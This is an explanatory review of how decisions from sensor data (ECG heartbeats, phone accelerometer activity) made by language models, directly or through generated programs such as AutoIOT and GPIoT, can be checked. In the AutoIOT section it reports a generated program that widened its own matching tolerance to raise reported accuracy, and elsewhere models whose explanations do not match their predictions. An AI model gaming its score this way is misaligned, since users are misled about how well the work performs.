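# Checking sensor-based decisions when a language model writes a program instead of giving the answer

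## Sensor decisions and what it means to verify one

A sensor-based decision is a judgement that a computer makes from measurements of the physical world. For example, a hospital monitor measures the voltage on a patient's chest and reports a slow heart rate, and a phone measures its own acceleration and reports that its owner is walking. Engineers used to write all the software that turns measurements into decisions. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do part of that work in two ways. In direct inference, the model receives the sensor readings in its prompt and gives the answer itself. The model can also write a program, called a synthesized program, that computes the answer when someone runs it on the readings.

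In *AutoIOT*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns plain-language requests into sensor programs. They argued for programs over direct inference partly on grounds of trust. Direct inference happens inside a "black box", they wrote, so users cannot see how the model got its answer, and it is hard to verify that the answer is correct and the application robust. Developers can, however, examine and interpret a program.

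Someone can examine a program and still be unable to tell whether it is right. How much harder it is to judge the program than to examine it depends on what "right" means for a decision that begins with a sensor.

### From a heartbeat to a column of numbers

*A Physical Activity Reference Data-Set Recorded from Older Adults* (Bourke, Ihlen and colleagues, 2017) describes how the accelerometer in a phone works. A tiny weight hangs on springs etched into silicon, movement shifts the weight, and the chip measures the shift electrically. The shift is proportional to the force on the weight, so the chip measures acceleration, including the pull of gravity. A phone at rest therefore shows 9.8 metres per second squared along the vertical, not zero.

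An electrocardiogram (ECG) starts as a voltage. Much work on heart signals, including that of Shen and colleagues, uses an old collection, the *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005), which contains 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people at a Boston hospital. According to PhysioNet's *Introduction* to the database, the engineers kept frequencies between 0.1 and 100 hertz, then took 360 readings a second (the sampling rate) from each of two channels. Each reading is a whole number from 0 to 2047, covering −5 to +5 millivolts, with 1024 standing for zero volts. One step is therefore about 0.005 millivolts, and a reading of 1229 means roughly one millivolt.

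A raw reading such as 1229 does not include its scale, zero point or sampling rate. These are recorded in a header file or the documentation, and a program that assumes the wrong ones will often still run without errors.

The readings also contain features that did not come from the heart. In the Boston recordings, the electricity supply added a 60 hertz hum, mostly while the engineers were playing the tapes back. They played some tapes at double speed, which put the hum at 30 hertz and its multiples, so a filter that removes only 60 hertz would leave part of it in. The tapes also slipped occasionally. In recording 114, the two signals are swapped, which PhysioNet says also happens occasionally in clinical practice.

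A single reading is rarely enough for a decision, so programs work on a window, a short stretch of consecutive readings treated as one input. In *Activity Recognition using Cell Phone Accelerometers*, Kwapisz, Weiss and Moore (2010) asked volunteers to carry a phone in a front trouser pocket, took 20 readings a second on three axes, and divided the data into ten-second windows of 200 readings. Each window was long enough to capture several repetitions of a movement, since their plots show a peak about every half second for walking and about every quarter second for jogging. A decision is a rule that takes a window and returns a label.

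### A program in four steps

One small program will serve as the example throughout. Patherya, Dhekne and Romero (2025), in *Flash-Fusion*, a system that restricts what such programs may contain, use the question of whether a patient has had any episodes of bradycardia, the medical term for a slow heart rate. A correct program has to:

1. find the R-peaks, the sharp spikes in an ECG that each mark one heartbeat;
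2. measure the intervals between neighbouring peaks;
3. convert the intervals to beats per minute;
4. flag the windows in which the rate is below 60.

If two neighbouring peaks are *n* readings apart and the device takes *f* readings a second, the interval is *n/f* seconds and the heart rate is 60 × *f/n* beats a minute. At 360 readings a second, peaks 300 readings apart give a rate of 72 beats a minute.

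Suppose the program assumes 200 readings a second, an ordinary rate for an ECG, and someone runs it on a Boston recording. The same heart rate of 72 comes out as 40, and the program wrongly flags it as slow. Patherya and colleagues list this mistake and two others: the program might compare the raw voltage with 60, or it might average the heart rate over a whole day, which hides short episodes. All three errors are silent because the program runs to the end and returns a plausible result.

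How much a check achieves depends on who runs the program and how often. A standing program, once finalised, makes every later decision without the language model, so checking it once helps every later patient. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs new code for each question, reads the output and then chooses the answer itself. Checking that code covers only one question, and the model may still misread the output. Some programs also contain a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions that anyone can read. Several of the activity-recognition programs from AutoIOT contain one, and the "black box" objection still applies to that part of the program.

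### Specification, correctness and robustness

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, which someone can check the program against. For example, "The rate equals 60 × *f/n*" is a specification of the third step. Verification is establishing that a program meets its specification. Strictly, this requires a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. Shen and colleagues use the word more loosely to mean reading the code and running tools on it, which is the more common usage in practice.

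Correctness has two senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the program agrees with its specification. Where no specification exists, it usually means that the program's answers agree with the facts. People measure this agreement on a labelled recording, which is sensor data for which someone has already written down the right answers.

Robustness is a separate property, meaning that the answer stays the same when the readings change by a stated small amount. Correctness does not guarantee it. As Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) explain in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, a program may give the correct output on each individual input even though a little noise in the input may change the output radically. They borrow two definitions from mathematical analysis. A program is continuous if arbitrarily small changes to the input cause only arbitrarily small changes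 to the output. It is Lipschitz continuous, which is a stronger condition, if there is a number *K* such that changing the input by ε changes the output by at most *K* × ε. Sorting a list is Lipschitz continuous with *K* = 1, since changing every item by at most ε changes every item of the sorted list by at most ε.

The usual culprit, they point out, is the if-then branch, where a tiny change can send the program down a different path. The heart-rate program has one in its last step. Two peaks 360 readings apart give exactly 60 beats per minute, so the program raises no flag. If noise moves one peak by a single reading, to 361, the rate becomes 59.8. The rate has barely moved, but a window that rests on that one interval now gets the opposite answer. (The peak-finder is worse in this respect, because a bump that only just counts as a peak adds a whole heartbeat.)

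Any program that says yes to some heart rates and no to others must switch answers somewhere, and near that point a small change in the readings can change the answer. So saying only that the program "is robust" means very little. A useful claim specifies the size of the change and the windows it covers, for example that a shift of one reading per peak never alters the flag when the rate is above 65.

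### Three questions inside "is it correct?"

When someone asks whether a sensor program is correct, they may be asking any of three things:

- Does the code match its written description?
- Does the description match what the user wanted?
- Does the result match the world?

The match between code and description is the easiest to check. The description may be a formal specification, or only the comments and documentation that come with the code. If it calls for the recording's own sampling rate and the code contains a fixed 200, the two disagree, and a reader can establish that without a patient or a recording. Where proof is possible, it applies to this match.

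Checking that the description matches the intention is harder, because the intention is in somebody's head. The fourth step, for example, was "flag the windows in which the rate is below 60". Suppose a window contains two intervals, one of 0.8 seconds and one of 1.25. A program that averages the two rates, 75 and 48, gets 61.5 and does not flag the window. A program that averages the intervals first gets 1.025 seconds, which corresponds to a rate of 58.5, and flags it. Both programs match the description. The doctor may have had one of them in mind, but more likely had never thought about the difference.

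The cut-off of 60 is a convention and is open to the same doubt. *Sex‐Specific Prevalence and Distribution of Electrocardiographic Variants in Healthy Vietnamese Freshmen* also uses a cut-off of 50 for "marked" bradycardia. According to *Abnormal electrocardiogram findings in athletes*, a European consensus statement, up to 80% of high-level athletes have a slow resting rhythm, and their heart rate may fall below 30 during sleep. A program that flags a sleeping cyclist follows the description correctly but doesn't help a user who wants to find people who are ill.

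Shen and colleagues scored heartbeat detection by counting a reported R-peak as correct if it fell within a set tolerance of the labelled one. When they told their system to improve the accuracy, the new program widened the tolerance, so more detections counted as correct and more false ones got through. Accuracy rose as requested, by the program's own measure. This happened partly because the program is asked in the paper's sample request both to find the peaks and to compute its own score. Shen and colleagues conclude that the user's requirements must be as complete as possible, and that writing them takes domain expertise and experience in building systems, although the method was meant to spare users the need for both.

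The match between result and world can fail even when the other two hold. A program that looks for R-peaks in the first channel may match its description, and the description may match what the cardiologist asked for, but the program will still fail on recording 114 because the channels are reversed. Sometimes the sensor's data can't provide the answer. A program can derive heart rate from the peaks in an ECG table, even though the table has no heart rate column, but as Patherya and colleagues note, nothing can derive a person's location from an accelerometer table. A language model may well write a program that returns a location anyway.

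A user can check direct inference against their intention, by asking whether the prompt expressed what they wanted, and against the world, by scoring the answers on a labelled recording as they would score a program's. But direct inference produces no code to compare with a description. If synthesized programs are easier to verify, the advantage has to come from that comparison, or from what reading the code reveals about the other two checks.

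### Why "walking" has no formula

Three of the four steps in the heart-rate program are arithmetic and easy to specify precisely, but no one can write an equally precise specification for a program that recognises walking.

*Consensus based framework for digital mobility monitoring* (Kluge, Del Din and colleagues, 2021) defines walking as moving the body's centre of mass forward using two legs, with the feet lifting in turn and at least one of them on the ground at all times. Stepping in place does not count. Specialists in technology, medicine and industry voted on the paper's definitions, and 51 of the 162 invited finished both rounds. This definition works well for a person who is watching, but a program can't use it as a test when its only input is three columns of acceleration from a trouser pocket, because the columns don't record legs, feet or ground.

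*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the same obstacle for detecting pedestrians with cameras. A formal specification needs a vocabulary of symbols for the things it describes. A camera supplies an array of pixels, and logic has no ready-made way to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

The vote has not settled usage either. In *Wearable Sensors in Gait Assessment for Parkinson Disease and Stroke*, Neumann, Albites-Sanabria and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 reports published since 2014 and found 13 definitions of a walking bout (one continuous stretch of walking). Another 17 reports gave no definition. Some of these reports predate the vote, so the counts don't fully show its effect.

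The remaining option is to define walking by example, which means collecting many windows, having people label them, and treating agreement with the labels as correctness. The labels then depend on the habits of the people who made them. Kwapisz and colleagues told volunteers what to do and entered the label on the phone while they did it. Their labels treated climbing and descending stairs as separate activities, though a person going upstairs is arguably walking under the wording of the agreed definition. Bourke and colleagues had trained raters label video of older adults and separated walking from shuffling. In *CAPTURE-24*, the true activity comes from a camera around the neck that takes a photograph every 20 to 40 seconds, while the wrist sensor takes 100 readings a second, so at least 2,000 readings between consecutive photographs have no direct observation of the activity.

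R-peaks are also defined by labeled examples, but those labels have held up well. For the Boston recordings, a simple automatic detector produced the first labels, then two cardiologists corrected them independently and settled their differences by consensus. By 2010, thirty years after the first release, users had found 23 isolated errors among about 109,000 beat labels, as well as one recording in which a whole class of beats was mislabeled.

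Raters disagree much more about walking, even allowing for the fact that they always differ more before they confer than after they reach a consensus. Bourke and colleagues' raters agreed about 90% of the time across all their categories. In *Identification and Quantification of Activities Common to Intensive Care Patients*, two people coding the same videos agreed least on walking and on transitions between postures, at 86 to 94%. When two programs are scored against labels like these, a difference of a few points in accuracy may only reflect which rater's definition of walking each program happens to match.

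## Answering directly from the readings, and what can be checked about it

A language model works on text, so direct inference begins by turning sensor readings into text. Xu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Penetrative AI*, did this with heartbeats from the Boston recordings, in four steps:

1. They cut the sampling rate from 360 readings a second to 72 and kept only the whole-number part of each reading.
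2. They took a five-second window and wrote out its 360 values as a row of numbers.
3. They put the numbers in a prompt with the task, a description of an R-peak and, in some versions, a search procedure and worked examples.
4. The model listed the R-peaks, and they worked out the heart rate from the list.

The first step, lowering the sampling rate, reduces precision, which Shen and colleagues list as a fault of direct inference. At 72 readings a second, peaks 72 readings apart give a heart rate of 60 beats a minute, and peaks 73 apart give 59.2. An error of one reading therefore changes the heart rate by about 0.8 beats a minute, compared with 0.2 at the original sampling rate.

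The prompt described the search procedure in plain words, without thresholds. GPT-4 was to judge the overall range, find each stretch that starts low, rises sharply and falls back, and take its highest value. GPT-4's average error depended heavily on which of these parts the prompt contained.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-4's average error (beats a minute) |
|---|---|
| Description of an R-peak | 81.84 |
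| Description and procedure | 92.40 |
| Description, procedure and one worked example | 1.56 |
| Description, procedure and two worked examples | 4.80 |
| One example of readings with their R-peaks, no procedure | 142.68 |

The best of these beat five standard peak-finding programs, which had errors of 3.60 to 9.24 on five-second windows. But with 30 seconds of data, the standard programs' errors fell to between 0.37 and 1.64. GPT-4, however, failed to produce an answer more often as its window grew from 2.5 to 10 seconds.

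Ji, Zheng and Wu (2024), in *HARGPT*, applied the same idea to movement. They thinned the data to 10 readings a second. The prompt told GPT-4 that it was an expert, described the device and where the person wore it, listed the possible activities and asked for a step-by-step analysis. On four activities from CAPTURE-24 it reached an F1 score of 0.795. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of reported cases that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found. The scores here are averages over the activities.)

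In *LLMSense*, Ouyang and Srivastava (2024) asked language models to judge whether an elderly person had cognitive impairment from four weeks of daily activities, and whether an office was occupied from light, sound and air sensor readings. Long records made the models less certain, so in one version the model first summarised the record and then answered from the summary. GPT-3.5 was right 76% of the time on impairment and 72% on occupancy. However, 12 of the 16 people were impaired, so always answering "impaired" would score 75% if each person counted equally.

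Later systems mostly add something to the bare prompt. In *SensorLLM*, Li, Deldari and colleagues train the model to connect readings with descriptions of their trends. *TRACE-TS* (2026) describes OpenTSLM, which takes time series as input alongside text, and Time-MQA, which trains existing models further on some 200,000 questions and answers. *RAG-HAR* (2025) looks up similar labelled windows and puts them in the prompt. In *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026), Cai, Guo and colleagues argue for large models trained on wearable data from the start, with or without language. These changes may well improve the answers, but none gives a reader a rule that leads from the readings to the answer.

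### A day of readings in one prompt

Models process text in fragments called tokens, and a model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. For the bradycardia question, Patherya and colleagues calculated that a day of ECG data takes about 86 million tokens. At 200 readings a second, an ECG produces about 17 million rows a day (200 × 86,400), and each row, with a timestamp and two voltages, takes about five tokens.

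The model Patherya and colleagues tested has a context window of 1.1 million tokens. At five tokens a row, it holds 220,000 rows, which is about 18 minutes of heartbeats, or 1.3% of the day. They report that "under 6%" of the day fits, which would require roughly one token a row, but the full day is far too long by either figure.

Thinning the data helps, but not enough to fit a full day of readings in the model's context window. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 720 values took about 5,100 tokens. At roughly seven tokens per value, a full day at 72 readings a second would take 44 million tokens, still 40 times the window.

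Someone could instead give the model the day's readings in pieces, but they would pay for every token. Patherya and colleagues put the cost at over $430 for one question about one patient's day. A summary is shorter, but if it leaves out a brief episode of slow heart rate (bradycardia), no one can find that episode from the summary. So anyone checking the answer "no bradycardia" first has to find out which readings the model received.

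### Testing the answers

When a language model answers directly from sensor readings, there is no code to inspect. A tester can still score its answers against a labelled recording, and can repeat the question, reword it, or add noise to the readings to see whether the answer changes.

Scores on labelled recordings vary widely with the set-up. Konak (2026), in *More Features Are Not More Evidence*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 1,800 windows from three public collections and found F1 scores between 0.05 and 0.24. Classifiers trained for the task scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on the same windows. Ji and colleagues had reported 0.79 with a much older model, but they gave it two or four activities to choose from, while Konak gave 6, 12 or 18. Konak also supplied summary statistics, such as the mean and spread on each axis, instead of the readings. A score therefore applies only to the collection,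 list of possible answers and data format used in the test. HARGPT answered 27.8% of Patherya and colleagues' questions correctly, and LLMSense answered 25.7%. Many of those questions need exact values from a whole table.

Some evidence suggests that direct inference works better than trained classifiers on new people. *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) reports that trained methods perform better on data like their training data, and language models perform better on unseen data. Ji and colleagues found the same for climbing and descending stairs. One trained classifier fell from 0.935 to 0.325 on new people, while GPT-4 scored 0.79, but the dataset covered only nine people. In Konak's tests, however, trained classifiers still performed much better than direct inference on new people.

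A model may also score well partly because it memorized some of the test data during training. Konak cites evidence that a language model could reproduce parts of public sensor collections. Xu and colleagues think memorization is very unlikely to have affected their test, because they thinned and rounded the numbers. Testing on a new patient's recording is still safer.

Repeating the question measures how consistent the model's answers are. A model chooses each token from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same output every time, but in practice it often doesn't. According to *GYROval* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero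 and got 80 different outputs because of how servers process requests in batches. All 1,000 outputs matched once the company used software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch. Such software slows a server down by about a third, and the commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs.

A model can word its answer differently when a prompt is repeated and still reach the same decision. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model, but its measure counts any change in wording. The effect on decisions seems smaller. *M-GATE* (2026) cites work in which accuracy varied by a few points between repeated runs. It varied most for models that write out long reasoning, where an early difference has more room to grow.

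Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the answer is right. Ouyang and Srivastava asked every question five times and called a result consistent if at least four answers matched. On the impairment task, the smaller models were more consistent than GPT-3.5 but less accurate. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked each question twenty times. The chance of a right answer was 0.291 on one try, and the chance of at least one right answer in twenty was only 0.340, so most mistakes were on questions the model got wrong all twenty times.

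Schumacher and colleagues also had a model reword each prompt ten ways without changing its meaning. The best and worst versions differed by 0.088 in F1 on average, when the average score was only 0.170. For one set of muscle signals, the gap was 0.228. A tester who tries only one wording can't tell how much the score depends on it.

Adding noise tests robustness, as defined in the previous section. The tester changes the readings in a window by a small stated amount and asks the model again. The answer may change even when the readings don't, so the tester also has to repeat the unchanged window to separate the effect of the noise from ordinary variation. If the noise changes the answer, that disproves a claim of robustness for that window. Finding no change is much weaker evidence, because the tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible versions. If each of 360 readings may go up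 by one step, go down by one step or stay the same, the window has 3³⁶⁰ possible versions. If a thousand random versions all leave the answer unchanged, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such random versions would change it. This result provides little evidence about disturbances with a pattern, such as mains hum.

Stable answers can even be a sign that a model is failing. Konak also tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Given 32 numerical features per window, Jev labelled 899 of 900 windows in one collection as walking. It would presumably pass a noise test, but its accuracy was 5.6%.

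All four checks test only a sample of cases. For a formula such as 60 × *f/n*, a few lines of algebra show what happens for every *n*. A language model computes its answer from billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a comparable rule for working out its answer to the next window, so the tester can only argue that the next window resembles the ones already tried.

### The explanation that comes with the answer

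Models can also explain their answers, but an explanation is not a substitute for the missing program, because it can influence the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, GPT-4's output describes a periodic signal with up-and-down movement, then gives walking as the probable activity. Without this kind of analysis, GPT-4's score on the four activities in their tests fell from 0.795 to 0.465. The benefit was not consistent in Schumacher and colleagues' tests, where step-by-step reasoning helped one model, hurt another and left a third about the same.

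In *TimeLitmus*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that cite a piece of evidence also predict correctly when that evidence changes. They gave ten models a history of numbers and a report of an event, such as recent traffic speeds and a road accident, and asked for a prediction and an explanation. Then they changed one factor, for instance the traffic history, so that by their rules the right prediction also changed. The models saw the two versions separately. Eight of the ten cited the traffic history in over 90% of cases. But among the cases where a model cited it, both predictions were right in only 4% to 22%, depending on the model.

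This measure is harsh because a model that used the traffic history but misjudged its effect would also fail, and these models got only 35% to 42% of ordinary traffic questions right. In a clearer example from the study, a model called MiniMax-M3 was given the same 30 days of share prices twice, once with an analyst's downgrade and once with an upgrade. In its explanations, it correctly described the downgrade as negative and the upgrade as positive, but it predicted a strong fall both times.

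Researchers disagree about how far this generalises. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and argues that models' explanations do help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, and the conclusions vary with the task and the model. A tester can sensibly treat the stated reason for a sensor decision as a guess about the model's behaviour. If the stated reason is periodic movement, the tester can remove that movement from the readings and ask again, which is another test on samples.

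Explanations are easier to check when something other than the language model makes the decision. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), fixed detectors identified the cause of 90% of 260 incidents in simulated equipment data. Four language models identified 5% to 41% of the causes when given the raw readings, and 47% to 59% when given the detectors' evidence. When the models only had to put the detectors' decision into words, 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed a set of mechanical checks, and none contradicted the decision.

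### What a poor answer may hide

A model that answers wrongly may still have detected the pattern in the data. Schumacher and colleagues tested this with five open models on six datasets, including muscle signals, accelerometer data and whale calls. They first scored the models' answers to prompts. Then they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the numbers the network had computed internally after reading the same prompt but before writing an answer.

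Three of the models also accept images, so they received a plot along with the numbers. Prompting these models gave average F1 scores of 0.15 to 0.26, which is worse than the 0.30 from random guessing. The probes scored 0.61 to 0.67. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the models contain much more information about the signals than appears in their answers.

Their own control considerably weakens that conclusion. They trained a probe on an untrained network with random weights, and it scored 0.583. Most of the improvement over prompting therefore comes from training a classifier on labelled examples, and what the language model had learned adds between 0.03 and 0.09. With no plot in the input, the probe on Llama (0.547) did slightly worse than the one on the random network (0.572). The study is still a good reason not to treat Konak's low scores as an upper limit. But it doesn't make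 direct inference easier to check, because a probe is itself a learned component. The probe also needs the labelled windows that direct inference was supposed to do without.

Direct inference is most attractive when nobody knows how to write the rule. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of the Wi-Fi networks around a phone. From names such as "EastPointCity" and "WiFi.HK", it inferred that the owner was probably in a shopping mall, possibly in Hong Kong. Across the test, its precision was 1.00 and its recall 0.97. A programmer could list the network names for one mall, but could hardly do so for every place a phone might go. The model's reasons are also unusually easy to check here, because anyone can look up whether EastPointCity is a mall, though this doesn't show whether that fact produced the answer. A synthesized program for the same task would probably have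 to pass the names to a language model, and the code would not show how that model interpreted them.

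## How a model turns a request into a sensor program

When Shen and colleagues simply asked a language model for a program to find R-peaks in the Boston recordings, it produced a few empty functions or imported software packages that do not exist. They then guided the model by hand, giving it a research paper on R-peak detection and asking for an outline of the algorithm, then more detail, then code for each step. The model combined the code, and they fixed the remaining bugs. The program eventually worked reasonably well, but only because someone knew which paper to choose and what to correct. AutoIOT automates this procedure, using GPT-4 to write the code.

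### From the request to a first version

The user describes the task in four parts: the target, any remarks, the program's input and the format of its output. In the heartbeat example, the target is to load every recording, detect the R-peaks and report the accuracy for each. In the remark, the user says they have only a zip file from the official website, and the input is the location of the data. The request doesn't specify the sampling rate, the channel to use, or how close a detected peak must be to a labelled one, so the model has to determine all three.

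AutoIOT first prompts the model to list the terms in the request that need looking up. For this request, the list was "MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database", "ECG data" and "R-peaks". A search tool then fetches definitions, preferably from Wikipedia, and AutoIOT stores the pages in a database that later steps can search by meaning. Users can also add research papers.

With this material in its prompt, the model first outlines the algorithm, then writes a detailed design that names a technique for each step without changing the outline. Every prompt up to this point repeats the user's request because the model may otherwise lose track of it.

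The outline and the design are the closest thing to a specification that AutoIOT produces, and a reader can check the code against them. But the model wrote them too, so if it misread the request when it wrote the outline, the code will probably contain the same misreading and still match the outline.

Next, the model writes one Python function for each step of the design, with comments and a description of the function's inputs and outputs. The empty functions and invented packages reappeared at this step in early trials. Shen and colleagues added rules forbidding both to the prompt, and had the model search the web to confirm that the packages and functions it uses exist.

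The model then joins the functions into one program and writes a user manual. Functions written separately may use different names for the same quantity, so the prompt includes an instruction to make the names consistent. Unlike a mismatched name, which usually stops the program, a mismatched unit lets it keep running with the wrong value. If one function returns the distance between two peaks as 300 readings and the next treats it as 300 milliseconds, the program calculates a heart rate of 200 beats a minute instead of 72.

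### Debugging and five rounds of improvement

AutoIOT runs the finished program on the user's data in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. If the program crashes, AutoIOT passes the error message to the model, which rewrites the code, and repeats this until the program runs. In Shen and colleagues' example, the first version crashed because it loaded the recordings with an argument that the loading function doesn't accept. The model corrected the line, and the second version ran and reported an accuracy of 0.85.

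This loop can only repair mistakes that produce a message for the debugger to pass on, so it can't repair a silent error such as a wrong sampling rate.

Once the program runs, AutoIOT gives the model the program's output and asks for a better algorithm. The model searches the web again, revises the outline and repeats all the later steps. In the example, a version with a new filter reached 0.94, and one with a better rule for recognising peaks reached 0.97. The prompt includes the instruction "Omit any warnings", presumably to keep the model focused on the results. This is risky because a warning is sometimes the only sign of an error that doesn't stop the program.

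After five rounds, the model compares the versions' results on the same data and picks the best version. Shen and colleagues chose five because accuracy improved little after that, while the time needed rose steeply. They suspect that the model loses track of earlier parts of a long conversation and its output becomes inconsistent. AutoIOT sometimes can't fix a bug or finish a program, so the user has to step in.

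Shen and colleagues switched off some of the steps to see which ones matter. They measured how many programs ran on the first attempt and how many rounds of improvement a program needed to reach 80% accuracy.

- Without web search and the database, slightly fewer heartbeat programs ran at the first attempt. Far fewer programs for recognising activities by radar did, and these never reached 80%. The radar collection was only a few months old, so the model did not know the dimensions of the data.
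- Without either the outline or the detailed design, results were slightly worse. Without both, the empty functions came back.
- Without feedback from earlier runs, about as many programs ran at the first attempt, but they needed many more rounds to reach 80%.

The last result suggests that getting a program to run and getting it to give good answers are largely separate problems.

### How accurate the programs were

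Shen and colleagues tested AutoIOT on four tasks and averaged the results of ten runs per experiment. For heartbeat detection, they compared its programs with five published detectors. AutoIOT's programs found heartbeats more accurately than two of them, Engzee and Pan-Tompkins, and placed the beats more precisely than Pan-Tompkins and a third, Christov. The accuracy figure depends on the matching tolerance, which one program widened after an instruction to improve its score.

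The other three tasks were all activity recognition. One used phone recordings that Kwapisz and colleagues had collected. For this task, Shen and colleagues compared AutoIOT's programs with five neural networks from the code-sharing site GitHub. The programs beat the two simplest networks and lost to the three more sophisticated ones. Shen and colleagues attribute the losses to tuning. A neural network has many settings, such as its size and how fast it learns, and people usually find good values by long trial and error. Some of AutoIOT's programs searched for good settings themselves but still did slightly worse than the best networks.

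The second activity task used the radar collection. In the third, which combined sound, depth images and radar, Shen and colleagues varied the request, and the language model changed the program to match. The program used a smaller network when they asked for low memory use, which made it faster but less accurate, and a larger, slower network when they asked for high accuracy.

AutoIOT also sent much less data over the network than direct inference. Producing the heartbeat program and running it on the recordings took 25 minutes and about 8 MB of traffic, mostly prompts. Direct inference on the same task took more than 50 MB, mostly sensor readings. The gap widens with each new patient's recording, because direct inference has to send it over the network, while the finished program processes it on the user's own machine.

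### Popular algorithms in the wrong place

Shen and colleagues noticed that web searches mostly returned pages about general-purpose algorithms, because popular pages rank highest. Such an algorithm may run well and still be a poor choice for the signal.

*GPIoT* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. MapCoder, a system that writes code using several language-model agents in sequence, was given the task of writing 100 programs for R-peak detection. Only 28 used a suitable algorithm. Three other coding models relied on `find_peaks()`, a ready-made Python function that finds high points in any signal. Their programs found over 80% of the true heartbeats but also reported many false ones.

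False peaks can make the program miss bradycardia because they make a slow heart look faster. At 50 beats a minute, neighbouring R-peaks are 1.2 seconds apart. If the program also counts a smaller bump 0.4 seconds after each beat, it measures intervals of 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. These correspond to 150 and 75 beats a minute, so the program never flags bradycardia.

A cardiac engineer reading the code could quickly spot `find_peaks()`, since it is a single function call. Other poor choices are harder to spot. In GPIoT's main comparison, MapCoder's heartbeat program used more advanced methods than the other programs, including a filter and an adaptive threshold, but performed much worse. Shen and colleagues think it processed the signal too heavily. Each step in such a program is a standard method, so a reader could easily approve them all.

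GPIoT runs on the user's computer and uses three versions of a smaller model, Llama2-13b. The first splits the request into subtasks, the second rewrites each subtask as a short specification with a target, inputs and outputs, and the third writes the code. Extra training on about 36,000 examples of splitting tasks and 35,000 of writing code taught the models methods specific to sensors. GPIoT's heartbeat programs used the Pan-Tompkins algorithm, which is designed for ECGs, and their precision was on average 64.7% higher than that of seven rival systems. A reader could also compare each function with its specification, although, as with AutoIOT's outline, a model wrote the specification.

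### A code scan and twenty users

Shen and colleagues also scanned AutoIOT's code after each round of improvement with SonarQube, a static-analysis tool that inspects code without running it. The early versions had several bugs and one security problem, which later rounds removed. Some "code smells" remained, which are poor style or potential weaknesses such as incompatible package versions.

This scan can establish only a small part of whether the code is correct, though they describe it as verifying correctness. SonarQube looks for patterns that are usually mistakes in any Python program. It can't detect that a sampling rate of 200 should be 360, because 200 is a valid number in Python and only someone who knows the recording can tell that it's wrong.

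In the user study, 5 experts and 15 non-experts asked AutoIOT for a program that recognises activities from radio-tag signals. Both groups' programs were more accurate than the neural network chosen for comparison. The experts' programs usually did better because experts gave more detail, such as the format of the data. The participants then ran the programs and rated from 1 to 6 their overall satisfaction, the coverage of their requirements, the readability of the code and manual, and the waiting time.

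Non-experts rated the code as more readable than experts did, but they were probably less able to spot mistakes in it. They also tended to describe their requirements less fully, which left them less to compare the program with.

The study asked participants only whether the code seemed clear, and no experiment in the paper measured whether they could find errors in it. GPIoT's user study, also with 20 participants, is a reason not to infer one from the other. Participants rated GPIoT's code about as readable as that of four rival systems, but rated its programs' performance higher.

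### What the finished program contains

AutoIOT's heartbeat program uses ordinary signal processing, and a reader can go through it piece by piece. Shen and colleagues found three main methods in it.

A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies between two limits and removes the rest. A reader who knows that the Boston recordings contain hum at 30 and 60 hertz can check whether the upper limit is low enough to remove it. A stationary wavelet transform separates the signal into slower and faster components, which helps to distinguish a sharp R-peak from a slow drift. An adaptive threshold sets the height a peak must reach to count as a heartbeat, and adjusts that height as the signal changes. If the threshold is, say, half the average height of the last eight peaks, a reader can tell that the program will miss any beat whose peak is lower than that.

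The code in the activity-recognition programs builds a neural network and trains it on labelled windows. It does not contain the rule that separates walking from jogging, because the trained network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Even a very small network has too many weights for a person to read. For example, a network might take a window of 200 readings on three axes, or 600 numbers, pass them through one layer of 64 units, and then choose between six activities. The first layer has 600 × 64 weights plus 64 constants, and the second has 64 × 6 weights plus 6 constants, which makes 38,854 numbers in total. A programmer can define this network in two or three lines of code, but those lines are the same however well it has learned to recognise walking.

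This learned component is as opaque as direct inference, but a reader can still check whether the code around it tests the network on windows it was trained on, scales new readings differently from the training data, or puts the activity names in the wrong order. These mistakes are common enough to be worth looking for, but finding none doesn't show what the network will do with the next window.

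A small trained network is easier to test than a large language model. It takes very little compute to run, so a tester can try millions of windows, and its weights stay fixed once saved. But training usually starts from random numbers, so training twice with the same code can produce two networks that give different outputs for some windows. Anyone checking such a program has to check one particular set of saved weights along with the code.

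The learned component can also be a language model. *ChainStream* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) had a model write programs from a small set of building blocks for handling streams of data, such as camera images, temperatures or messages. Three of the building blocks let a program choose an AI model, build a prompt and send it. In one example, the program has one model describe each camera image and another summarise the day's descriptions. A reader can see exactly when the program calls a model and with what prompt, but can't predict the reply, so that part of the decision is direct inference and just as hard to check.

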